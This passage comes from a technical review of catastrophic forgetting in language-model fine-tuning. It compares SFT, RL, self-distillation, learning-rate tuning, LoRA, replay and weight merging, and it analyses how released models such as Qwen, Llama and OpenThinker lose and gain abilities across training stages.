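| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

The Countdown comparison is less fair than the others because the SFT examples contained no reasoning, while GRPO let the model reason in its own way.

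RL differs from SFT in more than the source of the answers, so Chen and colleagues removed its other features one at a time. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers, learned less but generally forgot about as little. *RL's Razor* reports a matching result for chemistry, where on-policy training caused little forgetting even when it used only correct answers, while an off-policy method caused about as much as SFT even though it also used wrong ones.

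On-policy data need not be completely fresh to limit forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had a model write new SFT examples at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the target task. Examples written only once, before training began, were not enough.

That last result is a problem for the KL explanation. According to *RL's Razor*, sampling from the original model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly the correct distribution nearest to the original model's. SFT on those answers should therefore cause little forgetting, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it caused a lot. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their models. One possible reason is that the training steps were too large, so the model overshot its target.

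Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether self-distillation keeps the advantage of RL without needing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the others, whereas with SFT, performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next. Self-distillation also taught new facts better. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT.

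To separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of a good teacher, they also trained students on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers. On the new task, these students did better than those trained with SFT but worse than those trained with on-policy self-distillation. The comparison did not measure old abilities, so it does not show which of the two factors protected them.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. On the chemistry task, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. It did 4 points better than SFT with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. It also had trouble teaching models to reason in writing if they did not already do so.

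### Forgetting as lost probability

The usual theory of how SFT and RL differ starts from the direction of the KL divergence that each minimizes. SFT minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which penalizes the model for missing anything in the target. RL minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, which penalizes the model only for what it produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one might naively expect SFT to forget less, since it has to cover the whole target.

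Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under SFT and RL using two bell curves, one for old behavior and one for new. When the model was a single curve, SFT forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old behavior, compared with 0.70 for RL. When the model had two curves, RL moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT shifted probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

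Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the two-curve picture into theorems. The model produces old behavior with probability $\beta$ and new behavior with probability $1-\beta$. In the simplest case, where the two behaviors don't overlap and the model can already do both perfectly, the SFT loss on new data alone is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

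This is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1, and zero only when the old behavior has disappeared. SFT therefore removes old behavior that the model could still produce perfectly well. For RL, they assume a target that contains a share $\alpha$ of old behavior. The loss becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is lowest at $\beta = \alpha$, so the old behavior keeps its share.

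In this comparison, RL's target includes the old behavior and SFT's does not. If SFT trained on the same mixture, its loss would also be lowest at $\beta = \alpha$. The theorems therefore explain why training on new data alone risks forgetting, but they do not show that RL's direction of KL protects old behavior. In practice, the old behavior enters RL's target through the penalty for moving away from the starting model, yet RL forgot little in most experiments without that penalty. Self-distillation is another reason to doubt that the direction is decisive. Shenfeld and colleagues present the method with RL's direction, but their experiments used SFT's direction on answers the student had written, because it worked better.

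Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also study whether fine-tuning distorts the old behavior itself. In RL, they find that the distortion shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviors become more distinct. But their model has separate parameters for each behavior, whereas a real network uses the same weights for both. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) builds a model closer to a real network, based partly on Lee, Goldt and Saxe's teacher and student networks. In that model, the similarity between old and new inputs determines how much fine-tuning affects the old task, although the internal features stay fixed.

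### The learning rate

In their self-distillation study, Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the target task. This is standard practice, but it may select a setting that forgets far more than another with almost the same score. Jiacheng Lin and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026 that SFT with smaller learning rates damaged general abilities less while achieving similar performance on the target task.

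In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) applied this idea to the experiments that had supported on-policy training. Using Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use data, they compared two SFT runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the first with a learning rate of 0.00005 and 64 examples per step, the second with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 examples per step. The second run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but averaged 9.27 points higher across six older benchmarks.

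In the harsher run, IFEval fell from 73.3% to 40.1% and HumanEval from 64.0% to 47.4%, while MMLU lost barely a point. The gentler run kept IFEval at 69.9% and HumanEval at 61.2%.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell gives the change on the target task, then the average change on the other tasks.

| Target task and model | SFT, high learning rate | SFT, low learning rate | GRPO |
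|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 8B | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama 8B | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama 1B | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| IFEval, Llama 1B | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The low-rate runs also used smaller batches. Most of the forgetting that Chen and colleagues attributed to off-policy data disappeared with these changes. RL still did better than SFT on MMLU in the smaller model, and in the larger model it learned more on IFEval for about the same loss. The comparison probably favors SFT a little, because each case has only one GRPO setting.

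### Tuning for retention as well as learning

For their main comparison of SFT with self-distillation, Joshi and colleagues chose settings by a score that counts both tasks:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the target task and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is the average change across nine older abilities: writing code, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to bypass safety training, and refusing harmful requests. The researchers calculated $U$ on separate validation questions, except in tool use, where they had to use the same 97 questions to choose the settings and report the result.

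| Target task | SFT: gain, drop | Self-distillation: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was competitive with self-distillation on chemistry and tool use but worse on the bar exam. When the average drop in old abilities was limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also preserved old abilities across a wider range of learning rates, though it also caused heavy forgetting at high ones. Choosing SFT settings by the chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry and lost another 7.1 elsewhere.

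The score $U$ is a reasonable compromise, but a run can score well on it despite a serious loss in one ability. Since $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is an average of nine scores, a 9-point fall in refusing harmful requests lowers $U$ as much as a one-point fall on the target task. In the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the selected self-distillation run on chemistry lost 3.1 points on average, but its score for resisting attempts to bypass safety training fell from 32.8% to 19.0%. With SFT, that score fell to 24.9%. A developer who cares about safety behavior would need a separate limit on how far it can decline.

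Most of the forgetting occurred on free-response tasks. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tasks fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tasks with fixed answer options. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to express it in a usable form, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments on spurious forgetting. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to check this.

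They trained for only two passes through the data in their main experiments. A third pass at a low learning rate helped slightly but did not match the gains from higher rates, so some tasks do involve a trade-off between learning and retention. Chen and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they trained models on the models' own initial answers. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same target score, even with ten passes instead of two. Many of the bar exam's test questions are rewordings of training questions, so gains on it partly reflect memorization.

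Both sides now have evidence that off-policy training can preserve old abilities, including the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*. They still disagree about how much on-policy training adds when every method is tuned equally carefully, and on which target tasks. *RL's Razor* searched many SFT settings and still found RL better, but it used a smaller model than Joshi and colleagues did. Measuring the KL divergence of SFT runs with low learning rates would be a useful test. If it is small, the KL explanation could also account for their good retention. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved, but this did not distinguish runs with forgetting from runs without it.

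Tuning for retention need not take much compute. Measuring just three of the nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as measuring all nine on each of the three tasks. A simple search that lowered the learning rate whenever old abilities dropped by more than 2 points needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam was 2.7 points worse than the best, as measured by $U$.

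### Learning rates that follow the loss

A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but it may also limit learning when the target task consists of facts the model has never seen. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the lives of 200 invented authors. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the target task from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. A low learning rate reduced this drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy reached only 65.8%.

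Their method, FINCH, changes the learning rate during training. They prove that the forgetting caused by one small step is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the current loss on the target task. This suggests taking small steps when the loss is high, which is usually at the start:

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{L}}$$

A loss of 4 halves the base learning rate and a loss of 0.25 doubles it, up to a fixed maximum. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of recent losses. It reached 83.3% on the author questions with no average drop on the old benchmarks. In Llama-3-8B it reached 84.3%, with an average drop of 1.2 points.

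These results are better than those of any fixed learning rate in the comparison. But Prashant and colleagues selected each baseline by its target-task score, the practice that Joshi and colleagues criticise, so tuning the baselines for retention might have narrowed the gap.

### Model size and spare capacity

Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models forgot less, while Yun Luo and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger language models forgot more. Damien Kalajdzievski fitted a law in 2024 in which forgetting grows as a shifted power of the number of weights fine-tuned and the number of training steps. This law does not settle the disagreement, because fine-tuning can update far fewer weights than the model contains.

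Joshi and colleagues' reruns suggest one way both results could arise. The 8-billion-weight Llama model lost more than the 1-billion-weight one on both target tasks with high learning rates, but less on both with low learning rates. The larger model also started with higher scores, so it had more points to lose. Because the learning rates differed between the two sizes, the reruns don't isolate the effect of size, but they do show that which model loses more can depend on the training settings.

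Their tuned SFT runs on Qwen2.5 also lost less at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The larger model lost 1.3 points rather than 1.4 after chemistry, 1.6 rather than 2.8 after tool use, and 5.3 rather than 9.9 after the bar exam. But it also gained less on all three target tasks, partly because it was already better at them. On tool use it gained under 8 points, compared with 28.5 for the smaller model, so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

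Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that forgetting depends on how much unused capacity a model has. They cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights could then hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information, however much text it is trained on. If pretraining fills that capacity, new information has to replace old.

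Researchers pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Among models with 6 million weights, those with longer pretraining forgot more. Among models of different sizes with the same loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. The researchers also varied the strength of a penalty for changing the model's old predictions. With a weak penalty, every model learned Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong one, the small or heavily trained models could not reach the required loss within 100 passes through the data.

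The effect of size therefore depends on what one holds fixed. If a large and a small model have learned equally well, the larger one has more spare capacity. But developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text because they are cheap to run, which could make them especially prone to forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on up to about 17,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 7 to 20 that make the most efficient use of a training budget. Their controlled comparisons used very small models, though. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate alone could remove most of the forgetting, so a lack of spare capacity was not the main cause there.

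### Low-rank adapters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the small addition to the frozen original weights is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank (the width of $B$) is 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Dan Biderman and colleagues summarised their 2024 findings in the title *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

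Later results are less consistent. In Prashant and colleagues' test on invented authors, LoRA learned the new facts nearly as well as full fine-tuning, scoring 82.3% against 83.5% in Qwen3-4B. It also lost less on the old benchmarks than full fine-tuning did, dropping 7.4 points against 9.6 in Qwen3-4B and 5.3 against 9.0 in Llama-3-8B. Marek and colleagues, however, found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text.

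A low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in each, so even a rank-one update can make a large change in a direction that matters for the source task. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, measured the singular values of the matrix that LoRA adds to the original weights, which give the strength of its components. These values grew during training as accuracy on the original pretraining text fell. Wi and Park cap each value at a level based on the singular values of the original weights, and report that this reduces forgetting and improves performance on new tasks.

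The growth and the forgetting happened together, which is weaker evidence of causation than the improvement from capping. Wi and Park give a mathematical bound linking the two, but it depends on the smallest curvature in any direction. In a large network, that curvature is probably close to zero because many weight changes barely affect the source task, and the bound is then almost useless for predicting how much the model will forget.

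### Replay with the model's own text

Replay changes the training objective itself, so that forgetting the old task raises the loss. Marek and colleagues write it as

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. The original pretraining data is often secret or too large to store, but a language model can write text that resembles it. This is the same idea as the pseudopatterns that Robins introduced in 1995, except that a language model's samples look like real training data.

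In a small demonstration, a transformer with 2 million weights learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after the other. With ordinary training, it lost each earlier skill. When it generated examples of the old tasks before starting each new one, and trained on those examples as well, it forgot nothing.

In the 205-million-weight model, replay nearly eliminated forgetting during training on mathematics, and replaying text the model had generated itself worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. The best version of $L_{\text{replay}}$ was a KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities for every next token close to those of the original model. Ordinary training on the replayed text was only slightly worse.

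The difference mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not released this model's pretraining data, so they gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text much like pretraining data, including scientific titles and program code. With the KL penalty, replaying either this text or a substitute collection from another model's training data almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary training on the substitute text made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn yet another kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions.

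Replay also makes high learning rates safer. Without it, lowering the rate reduces forgetting but slows training. At low rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. In the English and Spanish experiments, replay let the model learn quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less, but replay had a much bigger effect than size.

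Replaying stored examples helps more when the model would otherwise forget more. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on school mathematics was 70.1% without replay, 70.5% with replay at fixed intervals and 72.5% with their own method, which replays an example more often when the model seems likely to forget it. Fixed replay helped more in a sequence of 11 tasks. It raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.0% to 63.8%, although scores on two other tasks fell by about a point.

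The results for self-generated replay in Llama may not extend to all its abilities. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, and Joshi and colleagues found the least damage on tests of this kind. The replayed text also resembled web pages and code more than conversations with a user, so replaying it may do less to protect the ability to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

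## Comparisons of released language models before and after further training

Developers often publish several versions of a language model, each trained further from the one before. Anyone can give the same questions to a version and its successor and count the answers that changed. Such comparisons cover training on a scale that few academic groups could afford, with the data and settings that developers use in practice. But the experimenter doesn't control the data or settings, so if answers change more between one pair of models than another, the difference can have many causes.

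Harmon and colleagues made about 30 of these comparisons, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and their descendants. They looked at three stages of training. In continued pretraining, a developer trains a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on a large amount of new text from one domain, such as code. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests. Reasoning training uses SFT, RL or both to teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

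The questions came from 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subdomains, which the researchers grouped into broad categories such as logic and science. The published version also includes six sets of open-ended mathematics problems. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of all questions, moderate if it affects 10% to 20%, and high above that.

### Gains and losses at each stage

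The table gives the percentage of questions that each model forgot and the percentage it gained, both corrected for guessing. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Further training | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 11.0 |
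| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct, 3B to 32B | 8.4 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 9.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, 7B to 32B | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
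| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker, three versions, 7B and 32B | 2.9 to 12.6 | 5.3 to 9.7 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B and 14B | 14.9 to 17.7 | 5.8 to 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning, RL on many computers | Intellect-2, 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Forgetting was mostly low or moderate. The largest gains were in mathematics and logic, when reasoning training started from a base model. QwQ and the DeepSeek models gained 22% to 35% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, 12% to 29% of the logic questions and about half of the open-ended mathematics problems.

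The heaviest losses were usually in the culture and knowledge categories. After instruction tuning, Llama forgot 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions. The tests cover less than these category names suggest, though. The culture category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge category includes counting objects and understanding short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests partly by how similar their forgetting was, which makes the differences between categories look larger.

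Forgetting a small percentage of all problems can be a large relative loss when the starting model was weak. On open-ended mathematics, the starting model solved 18.7% of the problems. After pretraining on code, the 32B Coder model failed more than half of these, or 10.0% of all the problems. It solved another 4.7% of all the problems that the starting model had failed, so the score fell to 13.4%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model may solve a hard problem in one run and fail it in the next.

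Each comparison starts from the previous version, so losses can also build up over several stages. Harmon and colleagues estimate that the general 7B Qwen2.5 model had the knowledge to answer 60.4% of the questions. They estimate 50.1% after pretraining on mathematics and 30.1% after the next stage, which produced Qwen2.5-Math Instruct.

Intellect-2 serves as an accidental control because its training barely changed it. An unchanged model with Intellect-2's accuracy would still appear to forget about 3% of four-option questions after the correction if it guessed afresh on every test. The measured rate for Intellect-2 was 1.3%, which suggests that strong models repeat many of their guesses, so the correction's known weakness may matter little for them.

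### Model size

Harmon and colleagues write in one passage that gains after instruction tuning increase with model size, but in their summary they write that gains decrease. Their preprint contains the same contradiction. In the published values for Qwen2.5 Instruct, forgetting fell steadily with size, and gains were smaller in the two largest models.

| Size | Known before | Forgotten | Gained | Gained, as a share of what was not known |
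|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 21% |
| 7B | 58.6% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 27% |
| 14B | 69.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 29% |
| 32B | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 30% |

The summary is therefore more accurate for this family, while the Coder models' gains had no steady trend. But larger models have fewer wrong answers to correct, so the last column divides the gains by the share of questions the starting model could not answer. By this measure, gains rose with size, including in the Coder models, where they went from 14% to 27%.

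The evidence that larger models also forget less after continued pretraining is weaker. In the Coder models, forgetting rose from 6.8% at 3B to 7.6% and then 8.0% at the next two sizes, before falling to 6.4% at 32B.

### Narrow and mixed training data

Reasoning models trained only on code or mathematics generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture of subjects. OpenMath2's starting model answered 79.1% of the culture questions correctly, and 49.9% of the questions went from right to wrong after further training. Harmon and colleagues suggest that mixed data, like replay, keeps the model using its old knowledge.

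The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mixture, because the models also differ in size, amount of data and starting point. OpenMath2, for instance, is listed with the models trained from instruction-tuned versions, but its listed starting scores are those of the Llama base model. Even among the OpenThinker models, forgetting ranged from 2.9% to 12.6%. Forgetting was low in models trained on small datasets, but among models trained on large datasets, the amount of data did not predict forgetting.

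Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL. This is consistent with the controlled experiments in which on-policy training forgot less, since those gave both methods the same starting model and task. RL does not guarantee against forgetting, as the RL models here include Qwen2.5-Math Instruct, which forgot 21.4%, as well as Intellect-2, which hardly changed. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues also report that open-source reasoning models got worse at core abilities such as perception, and warn of this risk in long RL training without measures to limit it.

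### Format errors and better use of old knowledge

Some of the apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the required form. The code-reasoning models sometimes gave a number when the test required an option's letter, and Qwen2.5-Math Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers, the results for Qwen2.5-Math Instruct looked less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same. The extracting model also saw the correct answer, which could have inflated the scores. A format error is still a loss to a user whose software expects a letter, but it is poor evidence of forgetting.

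The improvement after instruction tuning may come partly from different test conditions, as well as from better use of existing knowledge. On MMLU, which supplies most of the science, liberal arts and mathematics categories, the base models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, while the instruction-tuned models could reason first. A model might therefore do better on a multi-step problem only because it could work through the steps in the second test.

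Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model avoid most of this difficulty. The s1.1 and LIMO models gained only 5.8% to 9.1% overall, but 14% to 35% on open-ended mathematics. Reasoning training can evidently improve mathematical performance beyond what instruction tuning achieves, though the models may be making better use of knowledge they already had.

### Changes that knowledge tests miss

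*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of behavior, divided into three categories. "CAN" is what a model can do under ideal prompting, which includes knowledge, reasoning and performance in other languages. "WILL" is what it tends to do by default, which includes refusals and the length of answers. "HOW" is how reliably it carries out instructions, which includes following a format, using tools and keeping track of a conversation.

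They started from seven released, instruction-tuned models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, they did the further training themselves, on legal or medical material mixed with general data, so they knew what data it used.

One method was instruction tuning on 60,000 example answers. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

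$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model comes to favor $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the original did.

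Instruction tuning caused the largest changes. The next table gives the average change for each model family after instruction tuning on the legal data. The changes are percentages of the original score, so they are not comparable with Harmon and colleagues' figures.

| Behavior | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
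| Length of answers | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |

Performance in other languages fell most in the Llama models, by up to 29.4%, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Model size had no consistent effect. Training on legal data slightly raised the 80B Qwen model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following but lowered its multilingual score by 16.4%, a loss that the standard tests alone would not have shown.

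DPO did much less damage than instruction tuning. When Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same amount of data, mix of domains and learning rate for both methods, the average loss was under 3% with DPO and about 12.7% with instruction tuning. DPO still did some harm, including a 7.1% decline in the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests.

Applying DPO after instruction tuning restored some of what the models had lost. The Llama models' deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their coverage of relevant information rose above its original level. This recovery is weak evidence that the old behavior had survived in the weights, because the models could have relearned it from the preference data, which included general conversation and reasoning. The DPO loss also uses the original model as a reference, which may have pulled the fine-tuned model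 toward its old behavior.

Some changes counted as forgetting are harmless. Shorter answers, for example, may suit a legal assistant. The Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing information. Thede and colleagues count this as a loss, although elsewhere they describe it as a fault when models refuse such tasks too rarely. The declines in reasoning, multilingual performance and conversation are better evidence of damage.

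The results also weaken the case that mixed data prevents forgetting. Neither keeping general data in the legal mixture nor replacing the mixture with the same amount of general data consistently reduced forgetting. The models forgot less in some respects and more in others.

### Merging two versions

Merging tries to combine the abilities of two versions by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

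Averaging two versions of a model works best when their weights are close together. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, and the correct value of $w_1w_2$ is 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both correct, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of 1.56. The average of the nearby solutions (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.91) gives almost exactly 1.

Consistent with this, Harmon and colleagues found that the first 7B OpenThinker model differed from its starting point by only 1.8% of the size of the original weights. Compared with the starting model, a merge with $\alpha = 0.8$ forgot 3.6% of the tested MMLU questions and gained 4.6%. But compared with OpenThinker, it forgot 9.4% of the mathematics questions and gained 7.9%, so it lost some of the benefit of the reasoning training.

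OpenThinker3 had moved by just over 20%, and merging it with its starting model failed badly. The merged models forgot 26% to 34% of the questions compared with the starting model and often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Merging also failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had moved by 87%, but that result is hard to interpret because the starting scores in the tables for this merge match those of the Coder base and Coder Instruct models, not the general and Coder models named in the captions.

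In Thede and colleagues' tests, merging reduced forgetting, but it also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. LoRA involved the same trade-off, since models trained with lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. They used very low learning rates, so their models' weights had probably changed little, which may be why merging did not make the models collapse.

### Why released models seem to forget less

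Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and rate the forgetting in seven of them as high. One is the 2024 study that found fine-tuning can hide abilities without erasing them. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the training developers use causes far less forgetting than laboratory sequences of tasks do.

The ratings exaggerate the gap because they do not follow a common scale. Yun Luo and colleagues' study is rated high for a drop of about 10 points on MMLU, whereas Harmon and colleagues' own models get that rating only if forgetting exceeds 20% of the questions. There is still a real difference, since the estimated share of questions that the Qwen2.5 models could answer without guessing rose by 1.6 to 3.5 points after instruction tuning, at every size.

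Released models probably show less forgetting than models in laboratory experiments partly because they are trained differently. Laboratory experiments often train on one narrow task at a time, sometimes with a needlessly high learning rate, while developers can mix in general data and tune their settings for many abilities at once. In addition, most benchmarks for released models are multiple-choice, and controlled experiments found much less damage on such tests than on free responses.

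Selection is another likely cause. Developers normally test a model before they publish it, and they can retrain or discard one that has become noticeably worse. If ten training runs lose between 2 and 20 points and the developer publishes the best, outsiders see a loss of 2 points. The effect should be strongest on well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, which developers are most likely to check. Neither Harmon's nor Thede's group measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

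The models that forgot most are consistent with the idea that released models show less forgetting because developers reject versions that lose too much. OpenMath2 and the Nemotron code models are specialists, so their developers had less reason to reject a version that had become worse at general knowledge. However, narrow training data would produce the same pattern. Thede and colleagues' models had not been selected by a developer in this way, and they lost a good deal in areas that standard benchmarks cover poorly, even though they were trained on general data at low learning rates.

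Unrecorded differences in training data could also make retention look better than it was. If a developer's later data included material similar to the test questions, a model could relearn answers it had forgotten or learn new ones, and both would raise its later score. Developers could help separate these explanations by publishing the scores of the versions they rejected and describing their training data. Researchers could also repeat an openly documented training run several times and report every result.
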